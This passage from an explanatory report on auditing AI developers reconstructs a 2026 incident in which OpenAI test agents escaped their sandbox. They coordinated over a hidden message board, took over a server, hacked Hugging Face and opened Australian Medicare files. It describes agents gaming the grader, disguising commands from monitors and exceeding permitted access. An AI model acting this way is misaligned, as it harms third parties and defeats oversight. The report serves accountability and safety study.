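| The alert of 19 July to the shutdown of another version of the research model | 19 to 29 July | 10 days | A list of every running version and the shutdown logs |

Hugging Face noticed the intruders before OpenAI did. According to the commentator Dubach, it cut off their access on 13 July, six days before the alert that started OpenAI's response. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

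Agents attacking OpenAI's research systems triggered the alert on 19 July. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack on its systems. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to discover what they had done elsewhere.

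OpenAI had at least three earlier chances to notice the danger. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board on the package server, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in ExploitGym that were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

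The third chance came on 5 July, after the server had crashed. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. The responders took it offline, replaced it with a rebuilt version and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again.

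OpenAI admits that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know the message board existed or understand its significance, although its on-call staff had known about it for more than a week. So the monitoring worked on 27 June, but the decision and escalation that followed failed. An auditor should read the ticket from that day to find out who advised against stopping the test, how severe they thought the problem was, and whether the responders on 5 July ever saw the ticket.

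Two points in the timeline remain unsettled, the first being when the attack began. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions dated 9 to 13 July, but that activity inside the company's systems lasted only about two and a half days. An auditor who counts from the agents' preparations on 9 July, rather than from the first intrusion, will find a delay two days longer.

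The accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI, by its own account, became aware of its loss of control only after hearing from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert came first and Hugging Face then helped confirm the connection. Checking the alert log and the two companies' messages from 17 to 20 July should settle this.

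### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The exact day in August determines how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow notification.

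| Interval | Dates | Length | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to OpenAI's discovery | 18 June to August | 44 to 74 days | The Australian server's access log and the earliest message at OpenAI that describes the access |
| OpenAI's discovery to its notice | August to 10 September | 10 to 40 days | That message and the government's record of receiving the notice |
| Access to notice | 18 June to 10 September | 84 days | The access log and the record of receipt |

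OpenAI took ten days to tell the government if it learned of the access on 31 August, or almost six weeks if it learned on 1 August. Ten days might have been enough time to confirm what happened and find the right official. For comparison, signatories to the EU Code have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach to the authorities.

Even the date of discovery may be disputed, because software may have flagged the access well before an engineer or lawyer confirmed it.

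It is also unclear how sensitive the files were. California's complaint refers to attacks on "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information", which probably include this one. But a non-public file on a health insurer's server could contain anything from patients' claims to a draft web page. The Australian government could settle this by comparing its access log with the files.

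### METR's investigation

OpenAI brought in METR to examine the agents' behaviour while its own investigation was still under way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms in unusual detail:

| Term | What was agreed or provided |
|---|---|
| Staffing | Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, working under contract to METR |
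| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August |
| Scope | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July, dates that OpenAI chose |
| Access | More than 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 records of single agents' actions and reasoning, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000 |
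| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and METR could state whether it thought anything important was missing |

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were running on the research model. Many had an impossible task, because nobody could break into their practice program through the specified flaw. They looked for ways to cheat, found one another, and divided up the work.

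METR and OpenAI disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for solutions to the test. Fortune (2026) also reported that the agents were after answers, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so they could pass off a cheat as a real solution. Moving the solutions somewhere safer would therefore help if OpenAI is right, but do little if METR is.

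The two organisations also describe the agents' tampering differently. METR estimates that in about 7% of the records it reviewed, agents had disguised some of their actions by making one command look like another. All the examples it saw were small experiments. OpenAI reported that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both could be right if METR's records and those logs came from different sources. An auditor should check this by comparing some of the disguised actions with network records that the agents couldn't reach.

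METR had three people and six days to review 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long, so it had AI agents do much of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges that the agents made errors, such as missing a large amount of data for an early chart, and that one failed to make clear that an action was malicious. METR saw no sign that the agents lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

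This doesn't make the main findings unreliable. Where possible, the investigators checked the quotations and messages they relied on. They also traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. The numbers of agents and messages are probably about right, but METR's descriptions of what particular agents were trying to do deserve more caution.

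OpenAI also influenced what the investigators saw. It first gave them about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Selecting records this way could make the agents look more uniformly hostile than they were. After METR pointed out what was missing, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 records. Outside investigators therefore have good reason to ask how a company chose the evidence it gave them, and to request more after reading the first batch.

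METR's scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes, the attack on OpenAI's internal systems, and the earlier incidents in training. The Medicare access took place eight days before the period METR covered. An auditor of incident response can therefore learn a lot from METR's work about what the agents did, but almost nothing about whether OpenAI should have stopped the test on 27 June.

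According to The Decoder, METR has since urged wider investigations, in which independent researchers would examine the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. It seems best to investigate the basic facts quickly and then take longer over the causes and the response, since the public shouldn't have to wait months to learn which model was responsible.

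### Other companies and outside contractors

Anthropic, Meta and Google, like OpenAI, have had agents escape from tests. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The announcement came at least three months after the earliest of these tests.

An auditor comparing the four companies should ask what prompted each one to investigate. If a monitoring system raised an alert, the company's own detection worked, even if it was slow. If staff searched old logs only after reading about another company's incident involving Hugging Face, detection failed. The company still deserves credit for searching, because a company that never searches will have nothing to disclose.

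The comparison should also separate public disclosure from private warnings. A company could warn a victim within a day but wait two months to tell the public, or it could publish a general announcement before the victim knows it was affected. The early private warning helps the victim far more, because the victim can then change its passwords and look for anything the agent left behind.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an outside contractor runs the test. Suppose a developer hires a security firm to measure its new model's hacking ability. The firm builds the sandbox but leaves a network route open by mistake, and an agent uses it to break into an online shop. The firm has the network logs and can close the route. The developer controls the model and can find out whether its agents are doing the same thing elsewhere. Neither can complete the response alone, and each may assume that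 the other has warned the shop.

The firm is responsible for the open route, but the developer should remain responsible for the whole response because it chose the firm, supplied a dangerous model and probably agreed to switch off the safeguards. If that responsibility passed to the firm, a developer could reduce its recorded incidents by moving its riskiest tests to contractors.

Contractors can also create a gap in reporting. California's deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer may still report on time even if its contractor waits three weeks to tell it. The contractor has a reason to wait because admitting the mistake could lose it the client. The contract should therefore require the contractor to tell the developer within hours, preserve its logs and let the developer's auditor read them. It should also name one person who will warn any victim.

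If several developers hire the same contractor, one faulty sandbox may cause breaches at all of them. An auditor who counted these as separate failures would overestimate how careless the developers were, and might miss that the industry depended on a single firm's network settings.

### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The complaint's title page cites these laws but not SB 53, so the case may not test SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

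California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 violations by each, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, such as one for each misleading statement, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

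Some of the complaint's allegations closely match what OpenAI has published, while others go much further:

| Allegation | What OpenAI has acknowledged | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face | Staff investigated alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and some early signals could have prompted an earlier response | That anyone knowingly disregarded a danger, or that OpenAI's culture caused the attack |
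| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | It gave the state this figure itself, according to the complaint | How serious each event was, and how many affected other organisations |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | Its controls failed to contain the agents | That its earlier assurances were misleading when it made them |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | Nothing: it maintains that it has engaged constructively | What the state asked for, and what OpenAI withheld without good reason |

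The complaint describes more than 80 losses of control, not all of which were attacks. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website might count, and so might one that stole data. Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" could therefore mislead readers about the rest. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 incidents by the time of the lawsuit, leaving more than 50 unknown to the public. An auditor would ask for the whole list, the definition OpenAI used to compile it, and its reason for keeping each unreported incident private.

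California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to withhold some material, such as legal privilege or the risk of revealing a weakness it hasn't fixed. Whether it withheld too much depends on the subpoenas and on its written reasons for each refusal. The date of the first subpoena is uncertain. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) puts it in September, while IBTimes UK refers to one in October. There may have been two, since the complaint mentions "subpoenas".

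OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's technical report and stronger safeguards, and to the independent investigation (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Breaches at other companies suggest that the problem is difficult, but they don't rebut the more specific accusation that OpenAI's staff saw the warnings and carried on.

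No court had ruled on any of this when the state filed its complaint. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, but added no new evidence. The lawsuit could eventually produce some, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over records that METR never saw. Many of these records should still exist, because a group of 15 other state attorneys general had told OpenAI by 4 August to preserve everything related to the attack, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports.

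### Detection, notification and repair

OpenAI reported in August that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But engineers improved the system after studying this attack, so catching it again is a weak test. An auditor should run the system on older incidents that the engineers hadn't studied. The list of more than 80 losses of control would be a good source.

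On 27 June, staff received an alert, understood much of it and let the test continue, so more alerts wouldn't have helped. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for critical alerts addresses this failure to act, but an episode on 20 September suggests that the rule was hard to follow. According to the complaint, as IBTimes UK describes it, OpenAI detected an escaped agent within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before anyone stepped in. If that is right, detection had improved greatly since July, and stopping a run had become the slowest part of the response. The auditor would need to find out whether the alert counted as critical and who received it.

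Notification went much better for Hugging Face than for Australia, but the comparison makes OpenAI look better than it should. Hugging Face had already discovered the attack, stopped it and announced it publicly by the time OpenAI made contact. The Australian government seems to have depended on OpenAI to tell it, and it waited 84 days. A victim that hasn't noticed a break-in needs the fastest warning, because nobody there is changing passwords or checking what the intruder took. The auditor should therefore list every outside organisation that OpenAI's agents entered and measure how long each one waited.

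Repairs were the weakest part of the Hugging Face response. On 5 and 6 July, engineers fixed the weaknesses the agents had used, but the same kind of agent then went back to the same kind of test and soon found another weakness. A sealed rerun of the test might have shown that the agents would keep looking for a way out. OpenAI also didn't notice when agents took administrator control of the package server again on 13 July, so nobody removed what they left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found the leftover keys and used them to regain control.

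OpenAI's later, more thorough plan includes stronger isolation, wider monitoring and changes to training, which OpenAI found had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they should have left alone. OpenAI also promises rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, and on who may stop a test, warn an affected organisation or approve a restart. These rules directly address the failure of 27 June, but OpenAI published no due dates for them, so an auditor couldn't report that any of them was late.

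Another possible repair is to remove impossible tasks from the test. This would take away much of the incentive to cheat, though it wouldn't make the agents any more trustworthy. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. OpenAI would also need to know which tasks are impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that roughly 30% to 40% are, or about 270 to 360 tasks. If they are right, models have been credited with solving at least 70 impossible tasks, and somebody should check how they did it.

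## Auditors' access and independence

METR couldn't explain in its August investigation why OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue, because that question was outside the agreed scope. The access a company grants mostly determines what an auditor can conclude. How much readers should trust the result also depends on who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could edit the report.

### What the auditor needs for each procedure

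An auditor needs meeting minutes and approval files to examine a release gate, internal messages and private interviews to examine an escalation pathway, and raw logs to examine an incident. The table shows what an auditor loses when the company withholds each of these. It also covers training data, which matters when a safety test was part of the evidence for a release.

| What the company withholds | What the auditor can still establish | What the auditor can't establish |
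|---|---|---|
| Minutes and approval files | That a release gate exists on paper, and when the model went on sale | Who approved the release, what they had read, and whether anybody objected |
| Internal messages | How the company handled the concerns in its log | Whether staff raised concerns that nobody logged |
| Private interviews | What people wrote down | What people said aloud, and why some of them kept quiet |
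| Raw logs | Whether the company's incident report is consistent with itself | When an agent first escaped, and whether others did the same |
| Training data | How the model scored on a safety test | Whether the company had trained the model to do well on that test |

TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an example of the last problem from John Steidley of Palisade Research, who says that only someone with this kind of access can tell whether a developer trained a model specifically to pass a test of whether it resists being shut down.

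A company that refuses to hand over its minutes may instead offer a letter in which its lawyer confirms that the head of safety approved the release. Auditors call this a written representation. It is useful because the lawyer would be in trouble if it were false, but the auditor can report only that the lawyer confirmed the approval. Brundage and colleagues think that an auditor should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, and that an independent party should quickly settle disputes over access.

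An auditor may also not know what to ask for. Compute accounting, which tracks what a company used its computing power for, can help. If the known training runs and products account for only 70% of the work that a company's chips did in March, the auditor should ask about the other 30%, which might be a model that nobody had mentioned.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from a short study of one system to permanent verification of a whole company, with costs they describe as very uncertain.

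| Level | Length | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says about itself | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | That the areas examined are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Problems in areas nobody sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
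| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Very little | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

In an AAL-1 audit, outside auditors typically test a model for a few weeks, read an organisation chart and a few internal documents, and interview key staff about reporting lines. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documentation.

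In an AAL-2 audit, auditors also read release checklists, escalation logs and records of past incidents, interview staff in several departments, and repeat some of the company's own tests. A sample conclusion at this level is that the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". An AAL-1 auditor would have to take the company's word for most of this, so AAL-2 is probably the lowest level that is much use for a governance audit.

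AAL-3 auditors may examine any system or decision, and they review major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 is for readers who suspect the company would cheat if it could. It involves tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues compare it to the verification of arms treaties, and suggest the United States and China might eventually need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

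They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI because evaluators can already do it and even this level gives better evidence than a company's self-assessment. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, where a missed problem would probably matter most. This group might include any company that produced a system within the past year that was less than three months behind the best. They don't recommend the higher levels yet because nobody knows how to carry them out. With enough investment, AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

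Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to AAL-2. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in the Illinois law. Qualified auditors are harder to find than the money, and companies may object to letting an auditor read the material AAL-2 would involve.

A more serious limitation is that AAL-2 audits assume the company isn't deceiving anyone. Some of the most important disputes in this field are about honesty, such as whether Altman misled OpenAI's directors about safety approvals. An AAL-2 auditor might happen to find a document that settles such a dispute, but a clean AAL-2 report would be weak evidence that nobody lied.

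The levels also come from people with a stake in auditing. Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's policy research team, now runs the auditing institute AVERI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all get more work if companies took the advice. Few other people know how to audit a frontier developer, but this stake is a reason to want a second opinion on how much auditing is enough.

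### Clean rooms and tiered access

Companies object that every outsider who sees their secrets could leak them or have a laptop stolen. The worry is reasonable, since thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, as Brundage and colleagues note.

One way to limit the damage from a leak by any one person is tiered access, in which different auditors see different material. The lead auditor might read the approval files, while two specialists examine the model's weights at the company's offices under a stricter confidentiality agreement. But nobody sees everything, so the lead auditor has to make sure that the specialists examined the same model that the approvers signed off on.

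Another answer is a clean room, an isolated place or computer system where people can study confidential material without taking it away. Companies use clean rooms before mergers. Two rival airlines, for example, might need to know whether their prices overlap, but they can't let their sales staff read each other's contracts, because they would still be competitors if the merger fell through. Instead, a "clean team" that has no part in setting prices reads the contracts and reports only its conclusions. An AI auditor could similarly read months of raw logs on a computer with no internet connection, and leave with notes that somebody has checked for secrets.

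If only the company's lawyers check the auditors' notes, they may remove things that are embarrassing but not dangerous. It would be safer to agree in advance on a short list of forbidden subjects, such as details of the model's architecture, and to let an arbitrator decide disputes within a few days.

Auditors need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model to answer them. Engineers have tried to protect both sides' secrets by running the test inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that neither side can look into. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tested such a system, though only on small models. MINT Research quotes staff at Google DeepMind who wrote of another private test that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". These methods are promising for model evaluations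 but will help less with governance audits, which involve interviewing engineers as well as testing models.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work temporarily inside a company with access to non-public material. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

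| Assessor | Task | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, after OpenAI has asked for redactions |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation | One report, on released models only |
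| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Its findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals to help monitor and debug training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. This improves on earlier arrangements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, which is roughly 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for METR's team in August. These assessors can also examine models during training and internal use, whereas companies used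 to bring in outside testers only shortly before a launch.

Apollo's access to OpenAI is considerably limited. It can examine only agreed claims about particular models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. OpenAI can withhold material on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but an unfavourable document may also contain trade secrets, and OpenAI decides whether to withhold it on those grounds.

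Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in detail. Transluce's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's tests. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. This list is especially valuable because readers will at least know what information Transluce lacked.

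### Approved contacts and the attestation rule

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer who thinks her manager is hiding a faulty safeguard therefore can't discuss it with Apollo in confidence. Few employees are likely to try so soon after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute that involved their contact with outside evaluators.

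Under an attestation rule in Apollo's terms, quoted by thezvi, Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in October. If Apollo has the system's logs for that week, it can check the claim and publish what it finds. If October is outside the agreed period, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might confirm the engineer's account. If it declines to give an attestation, Apollo could report the refusal and say that it couldn't reach a conclusion about the monitoring.

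Such a rule is defensible, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours about another team's work, and a careful auditor would look for corroboration anyway. But OpenAI supplies the corroboration and controls most of the evidence that could replace it. To request an attestation, Apollo also has to tell OpenAI roughly what it heard. If only three people knew that the monitoring was off, OpenAI could easily guess who had mentioned it. A better rule would let the assessor take such a claim straight to a board committee, which could demand the logs without learning the engineer's name.

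The redaction rules create a similar problem. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because the conclusion is unfavourable. Readers might then learn that Apollo considers a safeguard weak without learning why. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious omission because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. But the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, so at least the people who oversee release decisions can read them.

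By early December, Apollo was complaining about how the pilot worked. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If this report from a minor outlet is right, Apollo may have some evidence on whether that training encouraged subversion, but little on whether models attempted it during internal use.

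### Altman's pledge of employee-like access

On 12 September, after Anthropic had made a similar commitment, Sam Altman pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics think the November agreements fall well short of this, and the assessors' own statements support this view. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This would make an audit of escalation almost useless, since early warnings are most likely to appear there. It matters less for a study of what happens inside a model, though an engineer who noticed a model behaving oddly might well have mentioned it only on Slack.

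Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and gives each assessor different terms. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls for much less access than Altman had promised. thezvi sees this as another sign of a retreat, but he thinks the four projects are worthwhile and the assessors credible.

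OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These statements could all be true even if OpenAI hasn't fulfilled Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, which will be a fairer test of whether OpenAI is working towards what he promised.

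The pledge was also vague, because employees' access varies. A salesperson can't read the training code, and a researcher may not be able to read the board's minutes. In October, METR suggested a better standard, that outside researchers should ideally have the access that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have". An auditor could test this by finding such an employee and comparing that person's access with their own.

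### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic also describes METR's access as employee-like. Its employees may answer METR's questions unless the subject is in an excluded category. By contrast, under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, an employee who isn't on the approved list can't discuss anything of substance until OpenAI is involved.

The difference matters most for problems that nobody anticipated. An Anthropic engineer who sees something strange in a training run can tell METR right away, provided that doesn't reveal anything in an excluded category. An OpenAI engineer with the same worry would first have to be on the list. How well Anthropic's rule works will depend on how broadly managers interpret the excluded categories, so an auditor should ask METR how often staff refused to answer and which exception they cited.

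### Whether anyone checks compliance with the rules

As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors at OpenAI has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety rules. Apollo, METR and Goodfire are studying models, and Transluce is studying tests of models. Even if all four did excellent work, we wouldn't know who approved the last release or whether anyone followed the 30-minute rule for critical alerts. METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents, which would have been closer to a governance audit, but the agreed scope was narrower than its proposal, as OpenAI acknowledged.

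The assessment that Transluce and OpenAI plan for 2027 might partly fill this gap. It would include information on how test results inform release decisions. Transluce could then find out whether a bad result ever changed a decision, although it would need to see the approval files to confirm that the right person had made the decision.

OpenAI has begun by offering assessors its models, but its published list of resources doesn't mention records of decisions, such as minutes or approval files. Security doesn't explain this choice, because those records are much less dangerous to share than the models. Legal risk may be a better explanation. California sued OpenAI on the day of the announcement, and a company facing a lawsuit has good reason to be careful about who reads its minutes. OpenAI may also think misbehaving models are the more urgent problem, which is defensible after the summer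 of 2026.

Anthropic came closer to promising a real compliance audit in its 2025 framework, where it committed to roughly yearly outside reviews of procedural compliance. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request reviews of Risk Reports, but these are no substitute, because a report could be accurate even if staff broke the company's rules when they released the model.

### Who pays, and who chooses

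Like METR in August, Transluce is taking no fee from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and a place to work. Taking no fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator still needs OpenAI's permission to study its next model. A harsh report could lead OpenAI to refuse that access, which matters more to a researcher than a fee.

Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment that depends on an audit's result, but they don't consider this sufficient, since an auditor may hope for more work next year. They also want audit firms to avoid relying too heavily on any one client. Other industries typically limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which would be hard to meet in AI. A firm that only audited six frontier developers, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each. It would need other business, and consulting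 for the same six companies wouldn't be a sensible choice.

Past relationships can affect an auditor's independence as much as money can. Apollo has already worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Its staff will therefore understand the systems quickly, but may find it awkward to report that methods they helped test have failed. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. thezvi thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work. The project may be good for safety, but it shouldn't count as an independent audit.

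OpenAI chose all four assessors, and Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI has approved. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening for security is sensible, but a company could also use it to exclude a known critic. Anyone checking the auditors' independence would want to know how many people OpenAI has rejected and the reason for each.

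A similar problem will arise under the Illinois law, because companies will be able to look for the most lenient firm that qualifies. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for an auditor who will accept less access. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and audit firms, and would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit. Many of the best-qualified people used to work at these companies and hold shares they can't easily sell, so under their proposal these people could still do specialist work under another lead auditor if they disclose their holdings.

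### Who oversees the auditors

An auditor can be independent and still do poor work. After the Enron accounting scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI that would set standards, inspect a sample of audits and withdraw accreditation from firms that audit badly. California's new laws on verification organisations and AI auditors are an early step towards such oversight.

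Until such a body exists, readers have to judge an audit mainly from what the auditor publishes about it. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that covers matters such as access and financial conflicts. Apollo insisted on the right to describe its conditions and limitations publicly. Readers can learn from these disclosures how much the auditors could see, but someone else would have to examine the same material to find out whether the auditors overlooked anything in it.

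### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The law there required many polluting plants to commission a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

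They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group carried on as before. The other 233 spent two years under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
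- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from using more honest firms.

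The plants' average emissions also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. This is perhaps the most encouraging result for AI, because it suggests that better audits can change companies' behavior as well as auditors' reports. But the researchers introduced several changes together, so we can't tell from the trial how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone.

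The analogy with AI companies fails in several ways. A technician can measure the soot from a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but no instrument can measure whether a head of safety took an objection seriously, and two honest auditors could disagree about it. The comparison works better for the factual parts of a governance audit. A second auditor could easily recheck whether the approval came before the test report, or whether the fingerprint of the released model matches that of the tested one.

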